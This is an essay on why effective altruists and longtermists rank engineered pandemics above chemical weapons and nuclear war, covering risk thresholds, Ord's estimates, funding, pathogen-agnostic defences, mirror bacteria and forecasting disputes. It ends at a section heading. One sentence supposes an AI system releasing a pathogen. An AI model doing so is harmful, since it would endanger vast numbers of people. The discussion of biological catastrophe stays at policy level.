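# Why effective altruists and longtermists prioritize engineered pandemics over other mass-casualty weapons

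## What separates a threat to humanity's future from a mass-casualty attack

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Many of its members think engineered pandemics deserve far more attention than other ways of killing large numbers of people. An engineered pandemic is one caused by a pathogen that someone deliberately modified or built, whether it was released in an attack or by a laboratory accident. Security policy usually groups biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), but effective altruists tend to rank engineered pandemics well above chemical and radiological weapons, above biological agents that do not pass from person to person, and often above nuclear war.

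The movement compares problems by their scale, their neglectedness (how little others are already doing) and their tractability (how much further effort would achieve). Neglectedness explains some of its stranger-looking choices, because work on an issue that others neglect does more good, all else equal, according to *What is effective altruism?*, an introduction on the movement's online forum. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a profile from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation close to the movement, treats the worst pandemics as neglected because little of the world's health-security money goes to them in particular. It does so even though it shows US biodefence spending rising from an estimated $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026.

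Judgements of a disaster's scale depend heavily on whether one accepts longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists worry most about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse without recovery. They consider a disaster that ends civilisation for good far worse than one that kills a hundred million people, even beyond the difference in deaths, because it also removes everything that later generations would have had. They therefore judge a weapon first by whether it could do permanent damage, and only then by how many people it might kill.

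### How large a biological disaster has to be

Biological disasters on this scale are usually called "global catastrophic biological risks", or GCBRs. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University proposed a working definition in 2017, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *2017 Annual Report* reproduces. A GCBR is an event in which a biological agent could lead to "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and the private sector could not control even together. The agent may have emerged naturally, escaped from a laboratory or been released deliberately. Left unchecked, the event would cause great suffering, loss of life and lasting damage to governments, economies, international relations, social stability or global security.

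That definition depends on loss of control and sets no death toll, as ContagionLive's *A Global Catastrophic Biologic Risk By Any Other Name* (2017) points out. The same article treats HIV/AIDS as debatable and excludes the 2009 influenza pandemic. In practice, people use the 1918 influenza as a benchmark. Watson (2018), a researcher at the Johns Hopkins center, offered 1918 "and above" as a shorthand in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a talk to effective altruists. The epidemiologists Simonsen and Viboud, in *Pandemics, Severity, and Context*, call 1918 the most recent global event to meet the definition. There is little agreement beyond that. *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019), based on interviews with 44 experts from 11 countries, found no readily shared idea of what a GCBR is.

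Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set a much higher threshold in 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*. Writing as a longtermist, he suggested that a biological event starts to endanger the long-term course of civilisation when it kills roughly 10% of the human population, or about 800 million people today. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, set the threshold for a global catastrophe between Watson's and Lewis's, at 100 million deaths, and used "existential" only for extinction.

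In a 2018 exercise that Watson described, former US officials worked through a fictional engineered pandemic that killed more than 150 million people in about 18 months. Such an event would meet Watson's test and Millett and Snyder-Beattie's, but its death toll would be only about a fifth of what Lewis's requires. When asked whether 150 million deaths would bring humanity to the brink, Watson answered that the world had shown resilience to a pandemic on that level before.

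Lewis uses antimicrobial resistance as an example of what falls below his threshold. As microbes become resistant to drugs, infections that doctors can now cure become dangerous again. In the worst modelled case he cites, resistance kills 100 million people over 35 years and cuts world output by 2–3.5%. Lewis accepts that this would be a disaster, but he does not count it as a plausible GCBR because humanity spent most of its past without antibiotics. Even losing the drugs completely would return people to conditions that their ancestors survived.

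The figure of 100 million is uncertain, but not by enough to make antimicrobial resistance a plausible threat to humanity's future. RAND Europe's *Estimating the Economic Costs of Antimicrobial Resistance*, which summarises part of the modelling that Lewis drew on, estimates that resistance would leave the world's population in 2050 between 11 million and 444 million lower than it would otherwise be. The top of that range assumes a world with no effective antimicrobial drugs, and is still well under a tenth of humanity. Lewis thought the models were too pessimistic anyway, partly because they left out any attempt to respond as resistance grew. Later work supports his view. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) forecasts 1.91 million deaths attributable to resistance in the year 2050, compared with the 10 million projected by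 an influential earlier review.

Some would include drug resistance on the list. *For the Good of the Globe*, a paper on states' moral duties, gives extreme drug resistance across many pathogens as an example of a possible GCBR. Lewis himself mentions the biosecurity scholar Saskia Popescu, who has argued that resistance could make an influenza pandemic deadlier, because many influenza victims die of bacterial infections that follow the virus. Some of this disagreement is about words, since Popescu may not use "existential" in the longtermist sense.

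Lewis calls the 10% threshold guesswork, and it is not based on a model. It is the upper limit of the disasters in the historical record, and so of what civilisation has demonstrably survived. Nobody knows how much worse a disaster would have to be to cause a collapse, and people also dispute whether humanity would recover from one. Lewis concedes that a reader could reasonably set the threshold higher, which would make biological threats to civilisation seem unlikely, or lower, which would shift priorities back towards conventional public health.

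### Harm that spreads and harm that does not

Most weapons could not come close to killing 800 million people, mainly because the harm they do doesn't multiply on its own. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) lists "exponential growth and self-propagation" first among the traits shared by hazards that could become global catastrophes. A contagious disease has this trait because each victim can infect others, but nerve gas, explosives and radiological weapons (which scatter radioactive material) lack it.

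The distinction depends on whether a weapon spreads from person to person, not on whether it is biological or chemical. Anthrax is classified as a biological weapon, but people catch it from spores and hardly ever from one another, so for this argument it belongs with nerve gas. When a Soviet military laboratory accidentally released anthrax spores over a town in 1979, about 60 people died, all of whom had been exposed to the spores.

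Deaths from a non-spreading agent grow in proportion to the quantity used, so an attacker who loses half the stock loses half the effect. If a hypothetical canister killed 100 people, killing 800 million would take eight million canisters, each of which somebody would have to make, transport and set off among people the others had missed.

Now suppose that one person has an infection and that each case causes two more. The first round of transmission adds two cases, the second four and the third eight, so the total after *n* rounds is 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. There are about 2,000 cases after ten rounds, 2 million after twenty and 2 billion after thirty. If a round takes five days, thirty rounds take five months. Starting with ten infected people instead of one would bring the same totals forward by only about seventeen days. The size of the initial release therefore barely affects how far the infection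 eventually spreads, whereas in the canister case it largely determines the number of casualties.

Real outbreaks do not keep doubling like this, and immunity is the most basic reason. People who recover usually gain some protection. Once half the population is immune, one of the two people each case would have infected is already protected, so each case causes only one more and the outbreak stops growing. People continue to be infected after that point, and in the simplest textbook model, with these numbers and no attempt at control, about 80% of people catch the infection before it dies out.

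People can slow an outbreak much sooner by changing their behaviour. They can stay at home, avoid crowds and wear masks, and governments can close borders and schools. If contacts fall by half, each case in the example again causes only one more. Such measures helped against COVID-19, but it still spread around the world. *For the Good of the Globe* cites the World Health Organization's figure of around 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about 0.2% of humanity.

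Medical countermeasures, above all vaccines, are another defense. Smallpox killed about a third of the people it infected, and Watson recalls that a single imported case in New York in 1947 led to only a handful of others, after which the city vaccinated some 2.5 million people. A worldwide vaccination campaign costing roughly $300 million over ten years then ended the disease in nature. Watson adds that this worked because smallpox had no animal host, infected people did not pass it on before they had symptoms, and the vaccine was very good. A different pathogen might have none of those weaknesses, and there might be no good vaccine for it.

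A contagious disease can threaten civilisation only if each case causes more than one further case on average. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number. When it is below one, an outbreak shrinks. With a reproduction number of 0.5, for example, 100 initial cases lead to 50 more, then 25, and so on, until the outbreak ends at about 200 cases in all. Such an agent is contagious, but it behaves much more like anthrax than like influenza.

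A disease also has to kill enough of those it infects. An outbreak that reached 80% of people would need to kill one in eight of those infected to meet Lewis's threshold. Amesh Adalja, an infectious disease physician at the Johns Hopkins center, said in an interview for ContagionLive's *Characteristics of a Pandemic* that one of the hardest parts of his work was separating GCBR-level pathogens from those that could cause devastating outbreaks below that level. He classed the 1918 influenza as GCBR-level, and SARS in 2003 and Ebola in 2014 as below it.

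Nuclear weapons fit this scheme badly. A nuclear explosion does not spread from person to person, and the number of people killed by blast, fire and radiation depends on how many warheads explode and where. But a large nuclear war could also harm people on continents where no bomb fell. In what is known as nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities could rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight, cool the planet and ruin harvests. According to Schoch-Spana and colleagues, much of the world assumed that the two superpowers threatened only themselves, until scientists' work on planetary cooling showed that every country's interests were at stake.

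Ranking engineered pandemics above chemical weapons requires a different argument from ranking them above nuclear war. For chemical weapons, a difference in scale may be enough, because infections multiply, unlike chemical injuries. Scale alone cannot place pandemics above nuclear war, because both could plausibly kill a large part of humanity. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the chance of a war that kills more than five billion people, they assumed that either nuclear weapons or contagious biological weapons would be the cause. The argument for ranking pandemics above nuclear war therefore has to rest on whether anyone would survive and whether the survivors could rebuild.

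### How bad pandemics have been

The fourteenth-century Black Death came closer to Lewis's threshold than any other event in recorded history. It killed 20–75 million people, about 10% of the world's population at the time. The 1918 influenza killed 50–100 million, or 2.5–5% of a larger population, and probably more than either world war. Civilisation survived both, and 80,000 Hours states that no known plague has destabilised civilisation worldwide.

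All of these numbers are uncertain. For the Plague of Justinian, which struck the Byzantine Empire in the sixth century, Lewis gives about 6 million deaths in the first outbreak, or 3% of the world's population, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie give 25 million and more than 10%. Lewis also cites a 2019 study that found little sign of a major disaster in the papyri, inscriptions and pollen of the period. He suspects that academic incentives inflate estimates of historical death tolls, and deliberately uses low ones.

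Single societies have fared much worse than the world as a whole. After Europeans brought smallpox and other diseases to the Americas, Mexico lost around 80% of its native population in the sixteenth century, and some peoples elsewhere lost as much as 98%. Disease probably caused much of this loss, though its effects are hard to separate from those of conquest. Watson links these epidemics to widespread social and economic collapse. The epidemics made little difference to the world's total population, because far fewer people lived in the Americas than in Europe and Asia, and an ocean had kept the two populations apart.

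No recorded pandemic has combined the reach of the 1918 flu with the death rates of the epidemics in sixteenth-century Mexico. Lewis thinks no law of nature rules out such a combination, although he considers it unlikely to arise naturally.

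## The longtermist case for putting engineered pandemics first

The best-known argument that people could deliberately produce a catastrophic pandemic comes from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped start the effective altruism movement. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated how likely various dangers were to cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 and natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. Of the specific dangers on his list, only artificial intelligence ranked higher, at 1 in 10.

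*Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) is an 80,000 Hours interview with Ord about the book. Ord described his risk estimates as subjective and accurate only to an order of magnitude, and he did not think his evidence would compel a reader to accept them. He published them because a phrase like "serious risk" could mean one in a million or something far larger. He factored in the precautions he expects people to take.

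An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, which is a large margin of error for these estimates. If Ord's pandemic figure were ten times too high, the corrected figure would be 1 in 300, still above his figure for nuclear war. If his nuclear figure were also ten times too low, nuclear war would be the greater risk, at 1 in 100.

### Why surviving so far proves little

Ord's low figure for natural pandemics is based mostly on how long humanity has lasted. *Homo sapiens* has been around for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had a 1% chance of wiping out the species each century, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 540 million. At a risk of 1 in 2,000 per century, it would be about 37%. Ord concludes that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 2,000 per century.

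Wiblin raised the obvious objection that only survivors can look back at their record, so they will always find a clean one. Ord replied that the length of the record is still evidence about the risk. If the risk were high, nearly everyone who ever asked about it would be asking much earlier in their species' history. He admitted that this kind of reasoning gets very confusing and that some theories of it would cause problems for his argument.

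The risk from natural pandemics is hard to estimate because human activity has changed it. Travel spreads disease faster than it used to, but people also understand germs, have antibiotics and live in many more places. Ord was unsure how these changes balance out and left his estimate at roughly the level of other natural hazards.

The same arithmetic puts almost no upper limit on human-made risks. Only about two centuries have passed since the Industrial Revolution, and surviving that long rules out little except a risk above roughly 50% per century. The record for engineered pathogens is even shorter. Ord said this only removes a reason for thinking human-made risks are low and doesn't show that they are high, so he needs a separate argument that engineered pandemics are dangerous.

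### Design and access

That argument starts with natural selection, which favours pathogens that spread. Killing the host matters only to the extent that it helps or hinders spreading. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible would select for different traits. Lewis makes the same point in his report for 80,000 Hours and adds that the life we observe is only a tiny fraction of what is biologically possible.

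Ord distinguished three ways an engineered pathogen might be released. Scientists sometimes make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it, and it could escape from their laboratory. A state could develop one as a weapon, or a terrorist group or cult could use one to try to kill everyone. From the first case to the last, the people involved are more intent on destruction but have fewer resources. Koehler pointed out that a military would normally try hard to avoid infecting its own people, which a group trying to kill everyone would have no reason to do.

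At the time of the interview, Ord thought such groups were perhaps the least likely source of a catastrophe because they were the weakest. But he guessed that individuals and small groups accounted for more of the 1 in 30 risk over the whole century than states did, because biotechnology spreads quickly. Students can sometimes repeat work that was at the frontier only a year or so earlier.

Invented numbers can illustrate his worry. Suppose that one person in 100 million wants to kill everyone. If only 1,000 specialists have the necessary skills, the chance that any of them has that wish is about 1 in 100,000. If 10 million people have the skills, the chance is nearly 10%, even though the wish is no more common. The calculation assumes that the wish is as common among skilled people as among everyone else. It also leaves out whether an attempt would succeed, which is the main point of disagreement.

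Ord's view of the risk from scientific research is less clear. In the interview he attributed little of the risk to it, since researchers were not making diseases thousands of times worse. About four years after the book came out, he wrote in *The Precipice Revisited* that the same kind of research was one of the sources of extreme pandemics that had most concerned him when he wrote the book. He also thought it quite possible that COVID-19 had come from a laboratory.

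Readers cannot check all of this. Ord said he had held back "quite a lot" when writing about biology because details of the worst possibilities would be an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. He hopes nobody answers when a sceptic explains why no disease could kill everyone and asks what would get around the obstacles. But he also thinks it would be wrong to simply trust people who say they have heard frightening things. He did not offer a solution to this problem, and I don't see one.

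### Why Ord put nuclear war so much lower

Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at about 2%. Multiplying the two gives his nuclear estimate of 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000.

The estimated risk from war is low mainly because a full-scale war would have only a 2% chance of ending humanity's potential. Even if such a war were certain, the existential risk would be 1 in 50, still below Ord's figure of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. With a 5% chance of war, the risk would reach 1 in 30 only if about two in every three such wars ended humanity's potential.

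Ord had expected a higher number when he began his research. He came to think nuclear winter was plausible and would be terrible, but he couldn't find a convincing story in which it was terrible everywhere. People in New Zealand and south-eastern Australia could fish in the nearby sea, and New Zealand is an unlikely target. New Zealanders might no longer be able to buy microprocessors from China, but Ord saw no clear reason why their industrial society would collapse. He was most persuaded by the views of the scientists then working on nuclear winter, who did not expect it to cause extinction. The astronomer Carl Sagan, an early researcher on the subject, had thought it could.

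The same reassurance would apply to a pandemic that spared New Zealand. Ord's ranking therefore holds only if a disease could kill billions of people and also either reach the places that a nuclear winter would leave habitable or damage the survivors' prospects in a way that a nuclear war would not.

Ord was cautious about whether survivors of a collapse could rebuild. He used "collapse" to mean a world with no civilisation anywhere, like the world of 15,000 years ago. He found it hard to see how nuclear war could cause that, and he took some comfort from civilisation having arisen independently more than five times. Wiblin answered that there had been only one industrial revolution. Ord said that some people were almost sure humanity would recover from a collapse while others gave it a 10% chance, and that there was very little evidence.

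Most of his remaining concern about nuclear war came from effects that nobody has modelled. Scientists did not suggest nuclear winter until 38 years into the nuclear age, and they may have missed other effects. A future arms race could also produce far larger arsenals than today's.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was two years from expiring, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had stopped funding it. He also thought stockpiles would probably grow, and his low estimate had relied partly on the size of existing arsenals. But even if both parts of that estimate doubled, to 10% and 4%, the result would be 0.4%, about an eighth of his figure for engineered pandemics.

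The 1 in 1,000 nuclear estimate also leaves out much of the danger of war between great powers. Ord thought such wars effectively contribute more than one percentage point of existential risk over the century. 80,000 Hours suggests that the risk of someone releasing a pandemic pathogen may be especially high during such a war. Preventing a great-power war could therefore be worth much more than the nuclear estimate implies, partly because it would make engineered pandemics less likely.

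### What expected deaths can settle

One can rank engineered pandemics above chemical attacks without accepting any of Ord's estimates. The expected deaths from an event are the deaths it would cause multiplied by its probability. The figures below are invented and cover one century.

| | Chance | Deaths | Expected deaths | Additional chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical attacks | Ten attacks, all certain | 1,000 each | 10,000 | None |
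| Nuclear war | 5% | 1 billion | 50 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 1 billion | 20 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The pandemic causes 2,000 times as many expected deaths as the chemical attacks, so it would still rank higher if it were a thousand times less likely than assumed in the table. This ranking does not depend on extinction, future generations or the chances of recovery. But it compares only the scale of the two problems, not where the next dollar would do more good.

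On the same measure, nuclear war ranks above the pandemic. It still does after including the chance of extinction, as long as only people alive today count. With a world population of 8 billion, the chance of extinction adds 8 million expected deaths to the pandemic and 0.8 million to nuclear war, bringing the totals to 28 million for the pandemic and about 51 million for nuclear war.

If extinction would also prevent a trillion future people from living, the expected loss of future lives would be a billion for the pandemic and 100 million for nuclear war, and the pandemic would rank first instead. With these numbers, about 25 billion future people, roughly three times the number alive now, would be enough to change the ranking. But if the two extinction risks were equal, counting future people would not put the pandemic first, however many there were.

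Whether pandemics rank above nuclear war therefore depends more on how likely someone thinks extinction is than on how much they care about the distant future. In this example, even a person who cared only about people alive today could put pandemics first, provided they thought the chance of one causing extinction was above about 0.4%. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 (about 3%) is much higher than that, but many people who disagree with him put the chance well below 0.4%.

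### How the argument became a funding priority

Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a large grantmaker that effective altruists have long worked with, began funding biosecurity about five years before COVID-19. It initially ranked the risks differently from Ord, guessing in an early report that natural pandemics were the largest current threat and that new biotechnology might create greater ones later.

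By 2017 Open Philanthropy's staff ranked deliberate attacks first, laboratory accidents second and natural outbreaks last. Zabel (2017) explained the ranking to effective altruists in *Biosecurity as an EA Cause Area*. Open Philanthropy was looking for events that could kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, so it concentrated on agents that spread easily rather than ones like anthrax. Zabel doubted that a natural disease would kill that many people, partly because she knew of only one confirmed case of a pathogen driving a mammal species extinct.

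Zabel acknowledged that the same kind of evidence counted against her first choice, since there had been few recent biological attacks. She called the ranking a best guess and thought the organisation might revise it. She also thought biological risks threatened the long-run future less than AI did.

In January 2017 Open Philanthropy made what was then its largest biosecurity grant, $16 million over three years to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) gives as reasons that biosecurity had little recent work on global catastrophic risks and little independent policy research in general. The center planned to spend only about a third of its total funding and staff time on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy was content with this because many of the systems that stop a small outbreak from growing would also help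 against the largest ones.

The programme is now much bigger. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page lists more than 140 grants worth over $260 million, and cites the possibility of human extinction as part of the reason for them. In its *Request for Proposals*, which closed in May 2026, the team expected to award more than $100 million that year. Coefficient Giving wanted to "spend more and spend faster" because it expected rapid progress in AI and biotechnology to increase the danger.

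These sums are small beside what governments spend on health security. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that the world spends about $130 billion a year on preventing and mitigating outbreaks. Lewis estimated that roughly $1 billion a year of existing spending helps against civilisation-threatening events. Ruhl's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a guide for donors from the charity adviser Founders Pledge, likewise describes the spending as misallocated.

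This neglect may continue for several reasons. Most of the people who would benefit from preventing extinction do not exist yet, and cannot vote or lobby. Lewis points out that a government might also regard the destruction of its own country as about as bad as human extinction, and so see no special reason to prepare for extinction. Zabel adds that biosecurity researchers had struggled for funding and tended to study smaller outbreaks, because those happen more often and make the work look relevant. She thought that discussing events that would kill more than a million people had been almost taboo until shortly before her talk.

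The agreement among these organisations is weaker evidence than it looks, because their conclusions come from an overlapping group of people and should not be counted as several independent assessments. Ord has been a trustee of 80,000 Hours since it was founded. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity fund, wrote a paper on extinction rates with Ord and another on biological extinction risk with Millett. Ruhl moved from Founders Pledge to Coefficient Giving.

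### Defences that do not depend on the pathogen

Tractability used to look like biosecurity's weak point because vaccines and drugs usually target particular pathogens, and an attacker might design one that evades them.

Snyder-Beattie thinks his plan, *The Four Pillars*, can overcome this difficulty. It combines protective equipment, measures to keep pathogens out of buildings or kill them there, early-warning systems and rapid medical countermeasures. The first three rely on limits that all pathogens share, so the defender does not have to guess what the attacker will make. Even a germ no one has seen before has to get into the body to cause an infection, and a good filter will stop it.

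Reusable respirators with rubber-like facepieces are the simplest example. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in August 2025, Snyder-Beattie said that wearing one cuts exposure by a factor of about 100. If an infected person and the person next to them both wear one, exposure falls by a factor of about 10,000. A much smaller reduction could stop an epidemic if enough people were protected. If each case would otherwise cause five more, cutting transmission by more than 80% makes the outbreak shrink.

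He hopes to bring the price down to about $10. A respirator that lasts 20 years in storage would then cost 50 cents per person per year, and $300 million would buy 30 million of them for people who have to keep working during a catastrophe. Respirators are uncomfortable over long periods and hard to talk through, and nobody can wear one all the time, so the plan also involves cleaning indoor air.

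Early warning would come from sequencing the genetic material in samples such as wastewater, without looking for any particular disease. A sequence that becomes steadily more common could reveal an outbreak before patients start arriving in hospitals. Ord likes this approach and cleaner air because both would help against ordinary infections and give an attacker little help. In Snyder-Beattie's plan, these defences give scientists time to develop a vaccine or treatment.

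No country has yet tried the whole plan against a severe pandemic. If it works, cheap and widely available protection would make engineered pandemics less likely to end civilisation. That would weaken the argument for worrying about them, but it isn't a reason against funding the plan now.

### Mirror bacteria

The case for general defences became stronger in December 2024, when 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria, a danger few people had considered. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use left-handed DNA and build its proteins from right-handed components.

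Nobody can make mirror bacteria yet, though 80,000 Hours reports that it might become possible in less than a decade. The scientists, some of whom had been working towards creating mirror bacteria themselves, feared that immune systems would fail to recognise them, leaving people, animals and possibly plants open to lethal infection. The scientists argued that researchers should stop unless someone could show that the work was safe, particularly as the likely benefits were small and other methods could probably provide them.

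Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that the chance of catastrophe if someone released mirror bacteria was probably more than 10%, but that he would not put it above 80%. The bacteria would have disadvantages, including a shortage of usable nutrients. He did not expect them to take over whole ecosystems, but he worried that small amounts might persist almost everywhere.

People would catch mirror bacteria mainly from soil, dust and other parts of their surroundings rather than from each other, so this would not be a pandemic in the usual sense. In that respect mirror bacteria would resemble anthrax, but unlike anthrax spores, they might keep multiplying across the landscape after an attack. They are a possible threat to civilisation because they could reproduce and spread without further help from whoever released them.

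The episode supports Ord's worry about dangers nobody has thought of yet. It is also encouraging, because scientists noticed the problem before anyone had built the organism.

### Why pandemics still come second to AI

80,000 Hours guesses that catastrophic pandemics are somewhat less pressing than advanced AI, though probably not massively so. It thinks AI is more likely to cause an existential catastrophe and that fewer people are working to prevent that. But biosecurity is a better-established field, and its experts agree more about what would help. Some people also find the danger of pandemics easier to believe in, because past ones have killed millions.

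Snyder-Beattie chose biosecurity for similar reasons. He argued that even someone who put the chance of extinction from AI at 30% could reasonably work on a biological risk of 1–3% if the work was neglected and tractable enough. By his count, fewer than 100 people worked full-time on the worst biological scenarios. 80,000 Hours also advises its readers to consider their own skills, since a biologist might do more good working on pandemics even if AI is the greater danger.

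## The dispute over whether an engineered pandemic could end civilisation

The highest and lowest published estimates of this risk differ by a factor of about 20,000, partly because they measure different things. Ord's 1 in 30 is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes a collapse that humanity never recovers from. Most other estimates cover only extinction.

One estimate of the risk comes from an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. Others come from simple models that Millett and Snyder-Beattie built in 2017. The most recent come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record on short-range predictions) debated threats to humanity for four months. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents the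 tournament's overall results, and *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* (Williams) covers the biological questions.

| Source | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | 3.3% | Existential catastrophe within 100 years |
| 2008 conference survey | 2% | Extinction by 2100 |
| Tournament: biorisk experts | 1% | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 |
| Tournament: superforecasters | 0.01% | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 |
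| Millett and Snyder-Beattie: bioterrorism | 0.014% | Extinction, per century |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie: biological warfare | 0.005% | Extinction, per century |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie: risky research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | Extinction or permanent collapse, per century |

The survey is weak evidence. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that its answers were subjective and that nobody corrected for who chose to respond. The respondents were attending a conference on global catastrophes, so they probably worried about them more than most people do.

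Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate for risky research starts from a US risk assessment, which put the yearly chance of a US laboratory accident causing a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. They doubled this range to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would cause an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". Assuming one in 100 instead would make the estimated risk a hundred times higher.

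### The bioterrorism model

Their bioterrorism estimate assumes that deaths from attacks follow a power law, in which the chance that an attack kills at least *x* people is *x*^(−0.5). Each tenfold increase in *x* therefore makes such an attack about a third as likely.

For five billion deaths, the formula gives a probability of about 0.000014, or one attack in 70,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks on this scale eventually lead to extinction as society breaks down. The resulting extinction risk is 0.0000014 a year, or about 1 in 7,000 per century.

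The assumed rate of one attack a year is too high for a formula in which every attack kills at least one person. The rate comes from a list of 42 incidents between 1972 and 2014, and only one of them, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed anybody. Counting only that incident would divide the result by 42, to about 1 in 300,000 per century.

The exponent of 0.5 is also doubtful, because it comes from studies that combine chemical and biological terrorism, and chemical weapons do not spread from person to person. An exponent of 0.6 would make the estimate about nine times lower, and 0.4 would make it about nine times higher. The model also extends the pattern from attacks like the anthrax letters, which killed five people, to attacks a billion times deadlier.

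A model based on past attacks cannot include future improvements in biotechnology, which are the main reason for Ord's concern. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their models conservative because of this limitation. I would not use such a model's result to argue that the risk is high or low.

Even by their lowest estimates, work on the worst pandemics is more cost-effective than work on small attacks. When they count future generations, reducing extinction risk saves years of life at least 100 times more cheaply than standard biosecurity does. If they instead heavily discount the future, basic healthcare is more cost-effective than either under their two history-based approaches, but preventing extreme events is still more cost-effective than preventing small ones.

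### How forecasters compared pandemics with nuclear war

The tournament is more useful for comparing pandemics with nuclear war, because it covered both. The nuclear figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* All figures are median forecasts for 2100, and a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

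| Group | Engineered pathogen: catastrophe | Engineered pathogen: extinction | Nuclear weapons: catastrophe | Nuclear weapons: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 4% | 0.074% |
| Specialists in each risk | 3% | 1% | 8% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters reversed the longtermist ranking. They thought nuclear weapons were about seven times more likely than engineered pathogens to cause extinction, whereas Ord's estimates imply that engineered pandemics are about 33 times more likely than nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

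The specialists' median estimate of extinction risk is higher for pandemics than for nuclear weapons, but by less than a factor of two. The two medians also come from different people, with seven biorisk experts answering about pathogens and 13 nuclear experts about nuclear weapons. Williams states that every group rated biological risk below nuclear risk, which does not fit these medians. For catastrophes short of extinction, both rows of the table show a higher risk from nuclear weapons.

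The biorisk experts and the superforecasters disagreed much more about extinction than about catastrophe. Their estimates differ by a factor of about four for an engineered catastrophe and by a factor of 100 for extinction. Dividing each group's median estimate for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough idea of why. The experts' figures imply that about a third of engineered catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about one in 80 for the superforecasters.

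It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. The organisers recruited some experts through effective altruist channels, and Williams does not consider them representative of the field. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, which is hard to reconcile with a 3% chance of at least 800 million deaths by 2100. Williams suggests that some may have been thinking of other routes to that death toll, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

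Superforecasters have a better-known record, but mostly on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found they did about equally well.

Karger and colleagues report that neither side changed the other's views much through discussion. The participants did not debate extinction from pathogens because the organisers feared that doing so would produce information hazards. The organisers instead asked for estimates of that risk in separate surveys, without reasons.

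### Whether Ord supports his estimate

David Thorstad, a philosopher who has written a long series of criticisms of existential-risk estimates, argues that Ord does not justify his estimate of 1 in 30. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) reviews the arguments about pandemics in *The Precipice* and finds well-known facts about laboratory accidents, weapons programmes and the spread of biotechnology, but no argument that leads from them to that figure.

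Ord lists pathogens that have escaped from laboratories and concludes that even the most secure laboratories are not safe enough for work on diseases as dangerous as the 1918 influenza. Thorstad replies that a repeat of 1918 would not end civilisation. He adds that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a US assessment that modelled at most 80 million deaths and did not mention existential risk.

Thorstad also thinks Ord makes the Soviet biological weapons programme sound more successful than it was. The programme employed 9,000 scientists at its height, but a weapons expert Thorstad quotes doubts it ever produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

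One reply is that success in battle is the wrong test, because armies want weapons they can aim and the danger here comes from a weapon nobody can control. The Soviet Union did work on weapons meant to spread among civilians. Ord's forecast also covers the next hundred years, and the technical limits of 1985 are poor evidence of what scientists will be able to do late in that period.

I think this reply answers Thorstad's argument from history but not his main objection. Better technology makes the past less reassuring, but we still can't infer from it whether the risk is 1 in 30 or 1 in 3,000. Vaccines, protective equipment and disease surveillance will also improve.

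They also disagree about motive. Ord's main example of a group that wanted to destroy humanity is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out nerve-agent attacks in the 1990s. Thorstad says this misdescribes the cult's aim. In a 2025 academic review, *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh says that Aum wanted to kill everyone except its own several thousand members. A group with that aim would still be extremely dangerous, but it would need a way to keep its members alive.

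### Five things that would all have to happen

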